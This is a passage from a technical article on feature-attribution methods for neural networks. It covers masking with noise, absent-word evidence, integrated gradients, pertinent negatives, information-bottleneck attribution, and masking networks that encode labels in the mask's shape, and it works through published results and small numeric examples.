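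Suppose now that hidden counts are replaced with those of a random training message, and that one message in ten contains "jesus" once. The output loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new outputs, in nats. (A cross-entropy loss against the original output differs only by a constant, so it gives the same masks.) If the mask hides "jesus", nine draws in ten change nothing and the tenth gives a loss of 1.075 nats, so the expected loss is 0.1075 nats. A mask that can only keep or hide each word will therefore keep "jesus", and show its absence as important, as long as the penalty for keeping an input is less than 0.1075 nats.

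Masks with intermediate values change more gradually, because letting in a small fraction of a word barely affects the output. If the penalty for keeping an input fully is 0.02, the best mask value for "jesus" is 0.81. That value falls to 0.46 at a penalty of 0.1 and 0.20 at a penalty of 0.2, and reaches 0 at a penalty of about 0.27.

How much hiding an absent word raises the loss also depends on how common the word is. If a share q of training messages contains "jesus", hiding it raises the loss by 1.075·q nats. At one message in a hundred, the increase is only 0.011 nats, even though the classifier responds to the word the same way. Hiding a word with a weight of −1 that appears in half of all messages would raise the loss by 0.015 nats, so the mask would rank its absence above that of the rare word with four times the weight.

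Words in the message have an advantage for the same reason. If one message in ten contains "mac", hiding "mac" usually sets its count to zero, with an expected loss of about 0.45 nats. That is four times the expected loss from hiding "jesus", which is equally common and has a larger weight but is absent from the message. So bootstrapped noise can reveal evidence from absent words, but hiding the absence of a rare word adds little loss, and most words in a vocabulary are rare.

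### What the published word lists show

Grimm and colleagues present four lists of 15 words. The first two come from the masking network with zero noise. The other two come from masks fitted to single messages, which used bootstrapped noise according to an appendix.

| Topic of the message | Replacement | Top 15 words found in the message | Top 15 words not in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macintosh hardware | zero | 5 | 10, including "memory", "controller" and "boot" |
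| Christianity | zero | 4 | 11, including "jesus", "church" and "worship" |
| PC hardware | random training messages | 12 | "bike", "sale", "time" |
| Religion, general | random training messages | 12 | "computer", "can", "for" |

The absent words in the first two rows look like a counterexample to the derivation, since there is no reason to keep any of them when the noise is zero. Grimm and colleagues suspect that their masking network lacks the capacity for such a large and poorly structured input. It passes each message through a layer of only 100 units before producing a value for every word in the vocabulary.

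This explanation works if the small layer retains a message's topic but not its exact words. The network must then give "memory" the same mask value in all similar messages. Suppose a share r of them contain the word, and hiding it there raises the output loss by Δ. If r·Δ exceeds the sparsity penalty for keeping the word, the network keeps it in all of these messages, including those that don't contain it. Hardly any hardware messages contain "jesus", so r is close to zero and the network hides that word.

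The message about Christianity supports this account. It contains "god", "faith" and "hell", but none of them is in the top 15. The top 15 does include "jesus", "church" and "worship", which do not appear in the message. The list seems to describe the newsgroup more than it explains this message.

The absent words in the last two rows are different. "Bike" and "sale" have little to do with PC hardware, but they fit two other newsgroups in the dataset, one about motorcycles and one for items on sale. "Computer" would suggest a different topic for the religious message, which also contains "apple". The classifier might change its answer if a random message brought in one of these words, so keeping their counts at zero would protect the output. "Time", "can" and "for" are common words, which bootstrapped noise would bring in often.

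This interpretation is based on six words in two lists, and Grimm and colleagues don't make it. Other explanations are possible. The two messages have only 17 and 16 distinct words, so a list of 15 may include some with very low mask values, whose order is close to arbitrary. Random draws during the optimisation could also have favoured a few words. The interpretation also depends on the appendix being right about the single-message masks, because the main text says that the language experiment used constant noise.

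The study also changed the noise and the type of mask together. Fitting masks to single messages removes the capacity problem, which could explain why far fewer absent words appear, but not why the remaining ones include words from other topics. Fitting masks to the same messages with each kind of noise could separate the two effects. With zero noise, every absent word should end at 0.

### The grid in the empty background

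The digit experiment provides more evidence about absent features because it includes tests of the explained model. Grimm and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 12 × 12 pixels and placed them at random positions on a black 28 × 28 background. The masks show the expected blob around each digit, but they also show the same grid of important pixels across the empty background in every image.

Grimm and colleagues infer that the classifier works in two stages, first detecting that a region contains a digit and then examining that region to identify it. On this view, the grid shows where the classifier checks for digits, so accuracy should be lower where the grid is missing. They tested this with 7 × 7 digits, which fit more easily into the gaps, and found that accuracy fell near the edges of the image, where the grid is weakest.

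They then created a version of the dataset with no digits in the bottom right corner and retrained both the classifier and the masking network. The grid disappeared from that corner, and the new classifier did worse on digits placed there.

The noise is another possible explanation. Hidden pixels take their values from another training image, so hiding the background can paste in a second digit. The background pixels are already black, so keeping one can help only by stopping the noise from making it brighter. A grid of kept black pixels would break up the strokes of a pasted digit, perhaps enough to stop the classifier from recognising it.

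The penalty would also favour a grid over a solid background. With β = 5 and 784 pixels, keeping all 640 pixels outside the digit's square adds about 4.1 to the loss, while keeping one in nine of them adds about 0.45. If a pasted digit halved the probability of the correct class, the output loss would rise by 0.69 nats. Preventing that rise would outweigh the penalty for the grid but not for the whole background.

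If this explanation is right, the grid should also be weak near the edges. About half of the 289 possible placements of a 12 × 12 digit cover a pixel in the middle of the image, but only 4% cover a pixel halfway along an edge, and just one covers a corner pixel. The noise therefore rarely puts anything at the edges that the mask needs to block.

The accuracy results don't distinguish the explanations, because the position of the training digits affects both the classifier and the noise. No training digit has its centre within about six pixels of the edge, while a 7 × 7 digit can have its centre less than four pixels away. The classifier could do badly near the edges because it wasn't trained on digits centred there.

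The missing corner is even weaker evidence for two stages. In the altered dataset, the original image and the replacement are both always black in that corner, so the derivation applies exactly. The mask would have no grid there with this noise, even if the classifier recognised digits in that corner perfectly.

The grid predicts where the classifier is likely to fail, as Grimm and colleagues say, and this is useful whatever the cause. It also suggests that the classifier uses the emptiness of the background, in that a digit there would change its output, but this doesn't require a separate detection stage. A more direct test would compare the effect of drawing the same small stroke on the grid and between its points. If the grid marks the places the classifier checks, strokes on the grid should change the output more.

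Bootstrapped noise therefore has its own drawback, which is that the mask value doesn't show why an input was kept. A mask may keep an input because its value supports the output, or because keeping it blocks something distracting in the noise. In a bag of words, the reason is clear when a word is absent, because keeping a count of zero can only block something in the noise. In a photograph, a mask might keep the space above a horse's head because it contains part of the horse, or because the noise could put a deer's antlers there. Trying a second kind of fill on the same region would help distinguish the two cases.

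### The same problem in integrated gradients

Integrated Gradients, which came up earlier with the product function, also gives no credit to inputs that equal its baseline x′. The credit for input i is

(x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i on the straight line from x′ to x)

so it contains the same difference as the mask gradient. When that difference is zero, the response of the model again makes no difference.

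Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, the method gives blood sugar no importance, although such a level would be fatal. They show the same effect in images, where a black baseline gives black pixels no importance even when they make up the object. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

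One alternative they discuss, called expected gradients, averages over baselines drawn from the training data. For a linear model with weights w_i, the average credit for input i is w_i·(x_i − E[x_i]), where E[x_i] is that input's average value. The documentation of SHAP, a software library that divides a model's output among its inputs, gives the same formula for SHAP scores when the inputs are independent. In the earlier example, if each word appears once in one message in ten, "mac" gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 towards the computer topic and the absence of "jesus" gets 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

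According to SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, what a film review leaves out, such as the word "bad", is often as important to a classifier as what it contains. This is plausible for a common word with a large weight. As with masks, the credit for a word's absence is proportional to how common the word is.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients, which use training data as baselines, often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. This may be a real fault, but a person's judgement that the background is irrelevant doesn't prove it. The empty space around a handwritten digit looks irrelevant, but a second digit there could change the classifier's answer.

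### Should absent features get any credit?

One reply is that the zero baseline works as it should, because a baseline is supposed to represent missing features and, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge, nobody would want a method to highlight missing features as important. In practice, a message lacks almost every word in the vocabulary, and someone who asks why the classifier chose a topic probably doesn't want a list of thousands of absent words.

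This reply depends on what zero means in the data. If a zero in a medical record means that nobody measured the patient's blood sugar, it makes sense to give it no credit. But a word count of zero is a measurement, and it is evidence like any other because it shows that the word is absent. A bag of words has no value that means "unknown", so setting a count to zero replaces one definite fact with another.

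A mask made with a zero baseline can still correctly show which words in the message would be enough on their own. It is misleading only when someone assumes the classifier doesn't use the hidden words.

Another experiment by Grimm and colleagues suggests a case where this would matter. They recreated a probably apocryphal story about a military classifier that learned to detect clouds instead of tanks. In their artificial pictures of forests, clouds appeared only when there was a camouflaged tank. The trained classifier failed to detect tanks when there were no clouds. For a picture with both, a mask made with bootstrapped noise gave the cloud high importance and the tank none.

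That mask exposes the fault because the cloud is present. In a picture of an empty forest under a clear sky, the classifier presumably answers "no tank" because there is no cloud. If the replacement is a clear sky, hiding the sky changes nothing, so the mask leaves it out. With bootstrapped noise, some draws put a cloud there, so the mask has to keep the sky to preserve the answer. Someone who examined only the pictures without tanks would need a mask learned with bootstrapped noise to have a chance of finding the fault.

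### Looking for absent features directly

One can search for absent features instead of relying on noise to bring them in. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call a feature a pertinent negative if its absence is necessary for the model's decision. They take the term from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever (pertinent positives) might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills (pertinent negatives) points to flu.

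Their method looks for a small addition δ to the input x that changes the predicted class. It minimises

c·D(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here D is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, with a lower limit so that the search doesn't keep increasing the gap. The next two terms keep the addition small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct realistic inputs, so the last term discourages additions that look unnatural. δ can only add to the input, so for a handwritten digit on a black background, it can add new strokes but can't erase existing ones.

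Pertinent positives come from a separate search that keeps part of the input and sets the rest to zero. This is much like a preservation mask with a zero baseline, so it also misses features whose absence matters. The search for pertinent negatives finds those features. For a digit classified as a 3, it finds a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. For a 4, it finds the line that would turn it into a 9.

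Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a network that rates invoices as low, medium or high risk. One invoice got a medium rating because it was for a risky type of product but came from a registered vendor. The pertinent negative was that the vendor wasn't on a list of forbidden parties, and an expert agreed that the invoice would have been blocked if the vendor had been on it. On 45 invoices, experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives.

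Those ratings show that the explanations are plausible, but experts can't tell from an invoice what the network computes. A second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the predicted class every time, on all three datasets in the study. This confirms that the network responds to the additions, though the search was designed to find additions that change the class.

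The method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so it can leave out other absent features that the model uses. Suppose the classifier of Macintosh messages also gives "church" a weight of −2. Adding "jesus" reverses the decision, while adding "church" only lowers p from 0.953 to 0.731, so the smallest set of whole words that reverses it is "jesus" alone. Unlike bootstrapped noise, however, the search doesn't depend on how common a word is, so it can find a rare word with a large effect.

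*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have led to a different output. A pertinent negative is therefore useful alongside a mask, because it shows one way to reverse the decision, while a mask is meant to show what supports it. Dhurandhar and colleagues think pertinent negatives are most useful when the classes are similar, as flu and pneumonia are. For classes as different as a microwave and an aeroplane, a list of pertinent negatives would probably overwhelm the reader.

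Another option is to explain a class on inputs from other classes. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. It argues that explaining a class only on its own images misses most of this evidence, because those images usually lack the concept. It therefore also examines images from other classes, where the concept is present and should count against the class being explained. The paper warns that a negative score on these images doesn't prove that the neuron encodes an absence, since attribution scores can be noisy.

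The same approach would work for the bag-of-words example, even with a zero baseline. In a message that contains "jesus" but not "mac", the probability of the Macintosh topic is σ(−4) = 0.018. Hiding "jesus" raises it to 0.5 and adds 0.60 nats to the loss, so a mask trained to preserve the output will keep the word if the sparsity penalty for doing so is smaller than that. Masks for religious messages can therefore reveal that "jesus" lowers the probability of the Macintosh topic, but zero-baseline masks can't reveal this for messages without the word.

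## Noise strength as the mask, with a penalty measured in bits

When random noise is mixed into an input, the strength of the noise limits how accurately the original value can be recovered. A mask can therefore control how much information about each input reaches the rest of the model by adjusting the noise strength, and the penalty can increase with that information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes–no question whose two answers are equally likely.

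Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, build on an older idea called the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Y the label to predict and Z a noisy version of X. The bottleneck looks for the Z that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards Z for predicting the label, and the second charges for everything Z reveals about the input. Schulz and colleagues call their method information bottleneck attribution, or IBA.

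### Where the noise enters

IBA leaves the explained model unchanged and adds noise to the output of one middle layer. In an image classifier, this output is a grid of positions with many numbers, called channels, at each position. Schulz and colleagues estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every number r in the grid, then pass on

z = m·r + (1 − m)·ε

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same μ and σ. At m = 1 the next layer receives r, and at m = 0 it receives noise of a typical size for that feature. The later layers learned to handle activations of a certain size, which is why the method weakens r as it strengthens the noise. As with the matched pixel noise described earlier, the match is exact only at the ends.

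The objective is to minimise

−log p(label) + β·(estimated information in bits or nats, summed over all k components)

Schulz and colleagues state β as a multiple of 1/k, which amounts to charging for the mean information per component.

In the per-image version, every m starts at about 0.993, so almost everything passes. Ten optimisation steps follow, each with ten different draws of noise, so one map takes 100 runs of the model. The method also blurs the mask while fitting it, because some layers skip positions in the grid and an unblurred mask overfits to that pattern. To make the finished map, the method adds up the information in all channels at each position and stretches the result to the size of the image.

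The other version, called the Readout Bottleneck, trains a network to predict the mask. It runs the model once without noise and gives the network features from several depths. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-image version, which scored better in their tests.

### The price of one component

The exact mutual information depends on the distribution of z over all possible images, which nobody can calculate. Schulz and colleagues substitute a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treat all components as independent. The penalty for each component is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its distribution for this image and the substitute distribution.

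To get a formula, measure r in standard deviations from its mean, x = (r − μ)/σ. For a given x, the mixture has mean m·x and standard deviation 1 − m, while the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard formula for two normal distributions gives

KL = ½[(1 − m)² + m²x² − 1] − ln(1 − m)

in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits.

| Mask value m | Price at x = 0 | Price at x = 2 |
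|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.95 bits |

The explained model doesn't appear in this penalty formula. At the same mask value, an unusual component value adds a larger penalty than an average one, whether or not the model relies on it. The model matters only through the output loss, which determines how much of each component is worth passing.

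The map shows each component's penalty, so it can rank components differently from the mask values. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two features, and the output loss is the expected squared change in that sum. A feature with value x, weight w and mask value m adds w²(1 − m)²(x² + 1) to the loss. Let the first feature have x = 0 and w² = 5, and the second x = 2 and w² = 1, so that hiding either one completely adds 5. With β = 0.5 per nat, the best mask value is 0.78 for the first feature and 0.70 for the second. The map still ranks the second higher, at 2.5 bits against 1.5, because its value is rarer.

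This penalty also keeps weak evidence that an L1 penalty would discard, since L1 removes an input completely when its benefit is below a threshold. For a small mask value m, the penalty here is about m²(1 + x²/2) nats. Its slope is zero at m = 0, so a component that gives any immediate benefit as m rises from 0 keeps at least a small m. The penalty grows without limit as m approaches 1, so the mask never passes a component perfectly.

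### An input at its average value

The same example shows why noise can detect an important feature that a fixed baseline would miss. If the replacement is always the average, hiding the feature adds w²(1 − m)²x² to the loss. This is zero at x = 0, however large w is. Grimm and colleagues found this blind spot with word counts of zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds w²(1 − m)² even at x = 0, because most draws move the feature away from its average. Protecting the feature by raising m then reduces this added loss.

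This test is weak for rarely active features because their σ is small. In the earlier classifier of Macintosh messages, replacing the count of "jesus" with counts from random training messages added 0.11 nats to the loss when one message in ten contained the word. This replacement tests the effect of the word appearing. Normal noise with the same mean and variance would add only about 0.06 nats, because it almost never reaches a full count of one and mostly makes small changes that no real message contains.

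### What a reading of zero bits guarantees

The penalty is zero only at m = 0, when the later layers receive pure noise in place of the feature. If the model still predicts the right class, it can do so without that feature. Schulz and colleagues therefore guarantee that regions with zero bits are not necessary for the prediction.

The false assumption of independence only makes the estimate too high, so an estimate of zero still means that no information passes. For a normally distributed feature at a fixed m of 0.5, the estimate averages 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.50 bits. With two identical copies of the feature, each with its own noise, the estimate doubles to 1.28 bits, but the true value rises only to 0.79 bits.

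But the network may still use an area it doesn't need. Schulz and colleagues motivate their method with a picture of a locomotive, where other maps might highlight the tracks but can't guarantee that the network ignores the locomotive. Their own map has the same limitation. If the tracks are enough for the right answer, the bottleneck can fill the locomotive's features with noise even though the network normally uses both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-bit area may still contribute when there is no noise, and that the per-image version may discard some of the evidence when a picture contains several objects of the same class.

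The guarantee also assumes that the noisy model gives an acceptable output. In an example with ResNet-50, setting β to 1000/k or more removes all the information and leaves a uniform map, but the probability of the correct class is then 0. A reader who saw only the map could conclude that the network needs no part of the image. Across the test images, smaller values of β also change the model's accuracy, which is 76.0% without the bottleneck.

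| β | Accuracy, per-image version | Accuracy, masking network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

The per-image version raises accuracy because it optimises the mask for the correct label, even when the model originally chose another one. Schulz and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of negative evidence. A region can therefore be assigned zero bits even though its evidence decided the model's original answer. At 1/k, the method also found support for the correct label on every image that the model had misclassified, so it isn't sound in the sense of Gupta and colleagues. Someone who wants to explain a mistake should use the predicted label as the target.

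A zero also applies to the chosen layer, not to the part of the image beneath it. Each feature in a middle layer responds to an area of the image much larger than its grid position, so even if the features centred on a wheel score zero, features centred beside it may still have passed information about the wheel.

Readings close to zero also need care, because small amounts add up. Schulz and colleagues extend their guarantee to these readings in their paper's abstract, but 0.05 bits at every position in a 28 × 28 layer totals 39 bits, and it takes only about 10 bits to identify one of 1,000 classes.

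### How the maps score

Schulz and colleagues compare IBA with ten other methods on ImageNet. In one test, they plot two deletion curves for each image, deleting the most important tiles first for one curve and the least important first for the other. The degradation score is the area between the curves. The other test uses 11,849 images in which a human-drawn box covers less than a third of the picture. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. The table gives the results for 14 × 14 tiles and β = 10/k. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with another gradient method.

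| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Inside box, ResNet-50 | Inside box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, per image | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, masking network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The differences in degradation between IBA and Guided Grad-CAM are small, and the comparison isn't quite even because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by a grid search on the degradation score but used the recommended settings for the other methods. IBA's lead on the box test is much larger, but a faithful map may include things outside the box, as in the earlier example of the car and the road.

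A third test gives some evidence that the maps depend on the model. When Schulz and colleagues randomised the final layer's weights, the similarity between the old and new maps fell by about 0.4 on a scale where identical maps score 1. Even randomising much of the network barely changed the maps from some competing methods.

### Putting the bottleneck on the input

Applying the noise directly to the pixels would avoid stretching a coarse map over the image. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found that IBA works badly near the input. In one photograph, a broom fades from the map as the bottleneck moves towards the first layer of VGG-16. They attribute this to the normal reference distribution, which is reasonable in deep layers but increasingly overestimates information in earlier ones.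 The inflated penalty then makes the mask remove too much.

Their method, InputIBA, has three stages. It first fits an ordinary IBA mask in a deep layer. It then trains a generator to find a pixel mask g whose noisy images produce the same distribution of deep features as that first mask. Finally, it fits the reported pixel mask m, using the noisy images from the second stage to define the reference distribution. The price of a pixel becomes

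KL = ln[(1 − gm)/(1 − m)] + [(1 − m)² + (1 − g)²m²x²] / [2(1 − gm)²] − ½

This penalty equals the IBA penalty when g = 0 and is zero for every m below 1 when g = 1. For a pixel with x = 2 and m = 0.5, raising g from 0 to 0.9 lowers the penalty from 1.18 bits to 0.04.

The penalty now depends on the explained model, because g comes from that model's deep features. But the zero-bit guarantee no longer holds for this penalty, since a pixel with g = 1 can pass without adding to it. The final mask also inherits omissions from the first stage. If the deep mask drops one of two redundant robins, that robin's pixels will probably get a low g and a high penalty.

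Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA's localisation on 1,000 images, using a score that accounts for how the importance values are spread inside and outside the box. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356, and Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations 0.421. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that tends to trace edges, also scored 0.421. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the pixels it ranked highest from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the classifier, accuracy didn't fall until about 70% of the pixels were gone. A map can evidently score well on localisation even if it highlights pixels the classifier doesn't need.

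InputIBA did best on ImageNet in the insertion and deletion tests, which agrees with its localisation score. In the retraining test, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better, but smoothing the InputIBA maps removed the difference. The extra stages add computation, and one map for VGG-16 takes 24 seconds.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Guan and colleagues (2019) had already applied learned noise to language models. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) cite that work for the point that mutual information isn't tied to a particular model or task. They apply IBA to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, both to score features and to follow how information moves through the layers.

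The choice of layer matters more for text. Zhang and colleagues placed IBA in a hidden layer of a recurrent network, which processes a film review one word at a time, and IBA marked nearly every word as important. The hidden state at each word also carries information about earlier words, so the score at that position reflects those words too. InputIBA, which masks the word vectors instead, picked out relevant words in the same review.

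*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains vision transformers with bottlenecks on the information that attention passes between image patches. This can show how much communication a model needs when communication is penalized, but it doesn't explain a model trained without the bottlenecks.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match, so the objective has no class label to preserve. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) instead uses the caption's embedding as the target when masking the image, and the image's embedding when masking the caption. Its method, M2IB, rewards high cosine similarity between the embedding of the masked input and the target, and penalizes the information the mask lets through, as IBA does.

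M2IB's scores have to be read differently from IBA's because M2IB doesn't match the noise to each feature. Its noise has mean 0 and a standard deviation set by hand, and its reference distribution always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and equals its mean in a given image, its IBA penalty at m = 0.5 would be 0.46 bits. Its M2IB penalty would be 5.0 bits if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, even though the value is ordinary for that feature. If the noise has any other standard deviation, even a fully hidden feature gets a positive penalty.

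Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, make four criticisms of bottleneck attribution. The random noise makes results vary between runs, and β strongly affects the explanation. KL divergence is never negative, so a map can't mark evidence against a match; in their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the subject is a dog. Finally, the scores don't directly measure a feature's effect on the output. This last point also follows from the penalty formula above.

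Their alternative, NIB, lets the noise shrink to nothing and multiplies all the features z in a layer by one number that goes from 0 to 1. The credit for feature i is

z_i × (average gradient of the similarity on the straight path from 0 to z)

This removes the randomness and β, and allows negative scores. But it is the Integrated Gradients formula with a zero baseline, applied to a hidden layer, so it gives no credit to features whose value is 0. It is also unclear what the bottleneck still restricts, because without noise, z can be recovered exactly from 0.1·z, and scaling the features down removes no information until the multiplier reaches 0.

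Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, still use noise, but object that earlier bottlenecks force an explanation even when the caption doesn't fit the image. They train a small network to predict a noise variance for each image-caption pair, so that unreliable pairs get more noise and influence the mask less. The predicted variance is consistently higher for captions they deliberately altered. It also starts high for vague but correct captions, but then falls with further optimisation, whereas it stays high for altered ones.

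Huang and colleagues also tested M2IB and NIB on Conceptual Captions, a collection of images and captions from the web. Confidence drop measures how much the match score falls when only the important parts remain, so a lower value is better.

| Confidence drop | Masked images, Zhu and colleagues | Masked images, Huang and colleagues | Masked text, Zhu and colleagues | Masked text, Huang and colleagues |
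|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2IB | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| NIB | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.27 | 1.13 |

The two studies roughly agree on images but rank the methods in opposite order on text. Even if they used different samples or settings, the large advantage Zhu and colleagues report for text looks fragile. Their own results are another reason for doubt. More steps along the path should approximate the average gradient more accurately, but the drop for text on this dataset rises from 0.21 with five steps to 0.47 with twenty.

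Huang and colleagues test the maps on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of particular objects. They measure how much each map overlaps the described object, as a percentage of the combined area of the two. With correct captions, TIB scores 16.3, M2IB 14.2 and NIB 12.0. With captions that contain errors, the scores fall to 11.8, 8.7 and 7.1. TIB scores highest in both cases, but all the overlaps are low.

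It is less clear that a map should fade when the caption is wrong. CLIP scores every image-caption pair, and if it gives a wrong caption a high score, someone investigating the error needs to know which parts of the image produced that score. TIB's predicted variance could be a useful warning about the pair, but using it to weaken the map may hide those parts.

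## Masking networks that put the answer into the shape of the mask

A masking network reads the whole input before it outputs a mask, so it can compute the label and pass it on through its choice of which components to keep. Papers on this problem call the model that receives the masked input the predictor. If the predictor has learned what each choice stands for, it can give the right output from a very small mask, and the values of the kept components explain nothing. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call this encoding the prediction in the explanation. It mostly happens when the masking network and the predictor are trained together.

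### A code that costs one pixel

Suppose every image is a row of four pixels. The two outer pixels are the same grey in every image. Each inner pixel is black or white at random. The image belongs to class A if the inner pixels match and class B if they differ. A classifier needs both inner pixels, because either one alone leaves the classes equally likely. Masking replaces each hidden pixel with a blank value that no real pixel has.

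A masking network and a predictor now train together to minimise −log p of the correct class plus a penalty of λ for each kept pixel. A mask that showed the evidence for the class would keep the two inner pixels. But the masking network can instead keep only the left outer pixel for class A and only the right outer pixel for class B, and the predictor can learn to identify the class from the kept pixel's position alone.

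| What the mask keeps | Output loss | Penalty | Better than keeping nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inner pixels | 0 | 2λ | for λ below 0.35 |
| Left outer pixel for A, right outer pixel for B | 0 | λ | for λ below 0.69 |
| Nothing for A, right outer pixel for B | 0 | λ/2 on average | for λ below 1.39 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0 | |

At every positive λ, both codes score better than the mask that shows the real evidence. Raising λ doesn't help, because the sparsity penalty for showing the real evidence outweighs the benefit once λ reaches 0.35, while the code with the smallest penalty remains worthwhile until λ reaches 1.39.

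Larger inputs allow much richer codes. In a 28 × 28 image, the position of a single kept pixel can stand for any of 784 labels, and there are 306,936 ways to keep two. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many components as classes, the best joint solution keeps at most one component. If the label is uncertain, different combinations of kept components can stand for different probabilities, so the predictor still doesn't need the components' values.

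### Digits classified from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues tested two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, which train a masking network together with a predictor. L2X fixes the number of kept inputs in advance, while INVASE penalises each kept input. The team also built another joint method, BASE-X, with the same optimiser and penalty as their own proposal, REAL-X, so that differences between BASE-X and REAL-X can't come from the optimisation.

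To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs with each component hidden or kept by a coin flip. These masks are unrelated to the label, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. With enough training, it gives the probability of each class based only on the values it receives. They then ran it on the masked inputs from each method. The results for handwritten digits are below.

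| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X kept one pixel per image. Its predictor identified the digit almost every time, while EVAL-X, given the same pixel, did little better than guessing. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by keeping a few pixels or none, much like the code with the lowest sparsity penalty in the example.

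Jethani and colleagues probably made this worse by how they chose the sparsity settings. For each method, they took the sparsest setting that kept accuracy within 5% of a model that sees the whole image. This favours masks that encode the answer in their shape, since they keep accuracy high while showing almost none of the image, although it is a natural way to pick a penalty.

The problem also appeared in chest X-rays labelled as normal or as showing an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the masks for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. These rankings measure plausibility, but here they are consistent with the EVAL-X results.

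### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

A joint method can also show real evidence but leave out the input that made that evidence relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. If the mask shows the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the mask never has to show troponin, even though it matters for every patient.

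Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control flow features and prove that, when each branch uses a different set of inputs, the best joint solution leaves them out. They tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one input determines which of the others produce the label. REAL-X always kept that input. L2X kept it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47% and BASE-X in 25% to 35%.

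EVAL-X is much less sensitive to these omissions than to one-pixel codes. On the same data, INVASE's accuracy was only 2 to 5 percentage points lower with EVAL-X than with its own predictor, and L2X's hardly fell. Someone looking for a sharp drop would not have noticed that one input was missing from more than half of the masks.

The replacement value can also carry a code. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, study what happens when hidden inputs always become 0. The predictor can learn to treat an exact 0 in the controlling input as "positive", so the mask needs to show that input only when it is negative. They prove that a joint method can hide such an input at least as often as it falls in its most common range, without losing accuracy. In their data, that is half the time. INVASE kept the controlling input in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, both close to this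 bound.

A mask learned for a frozen model can also omit the controlling input, even when the mask's shape doesn't encode the answer. If the replacement keeps the model on the same branch, hiding that input doesn't change the output. Grimm and colleagues found this problem with absent words.

### Keeping the predictor from learning the code

REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and uses that predictor to train the masking network. The predictor's training never uses the masking network's choices, so the two can't learn to pass the answer through the shape of the mask. One drawback is that REAL-X keeps more irrelevant inputs. On the artificial data, they made up 3% to 11% of its selections, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

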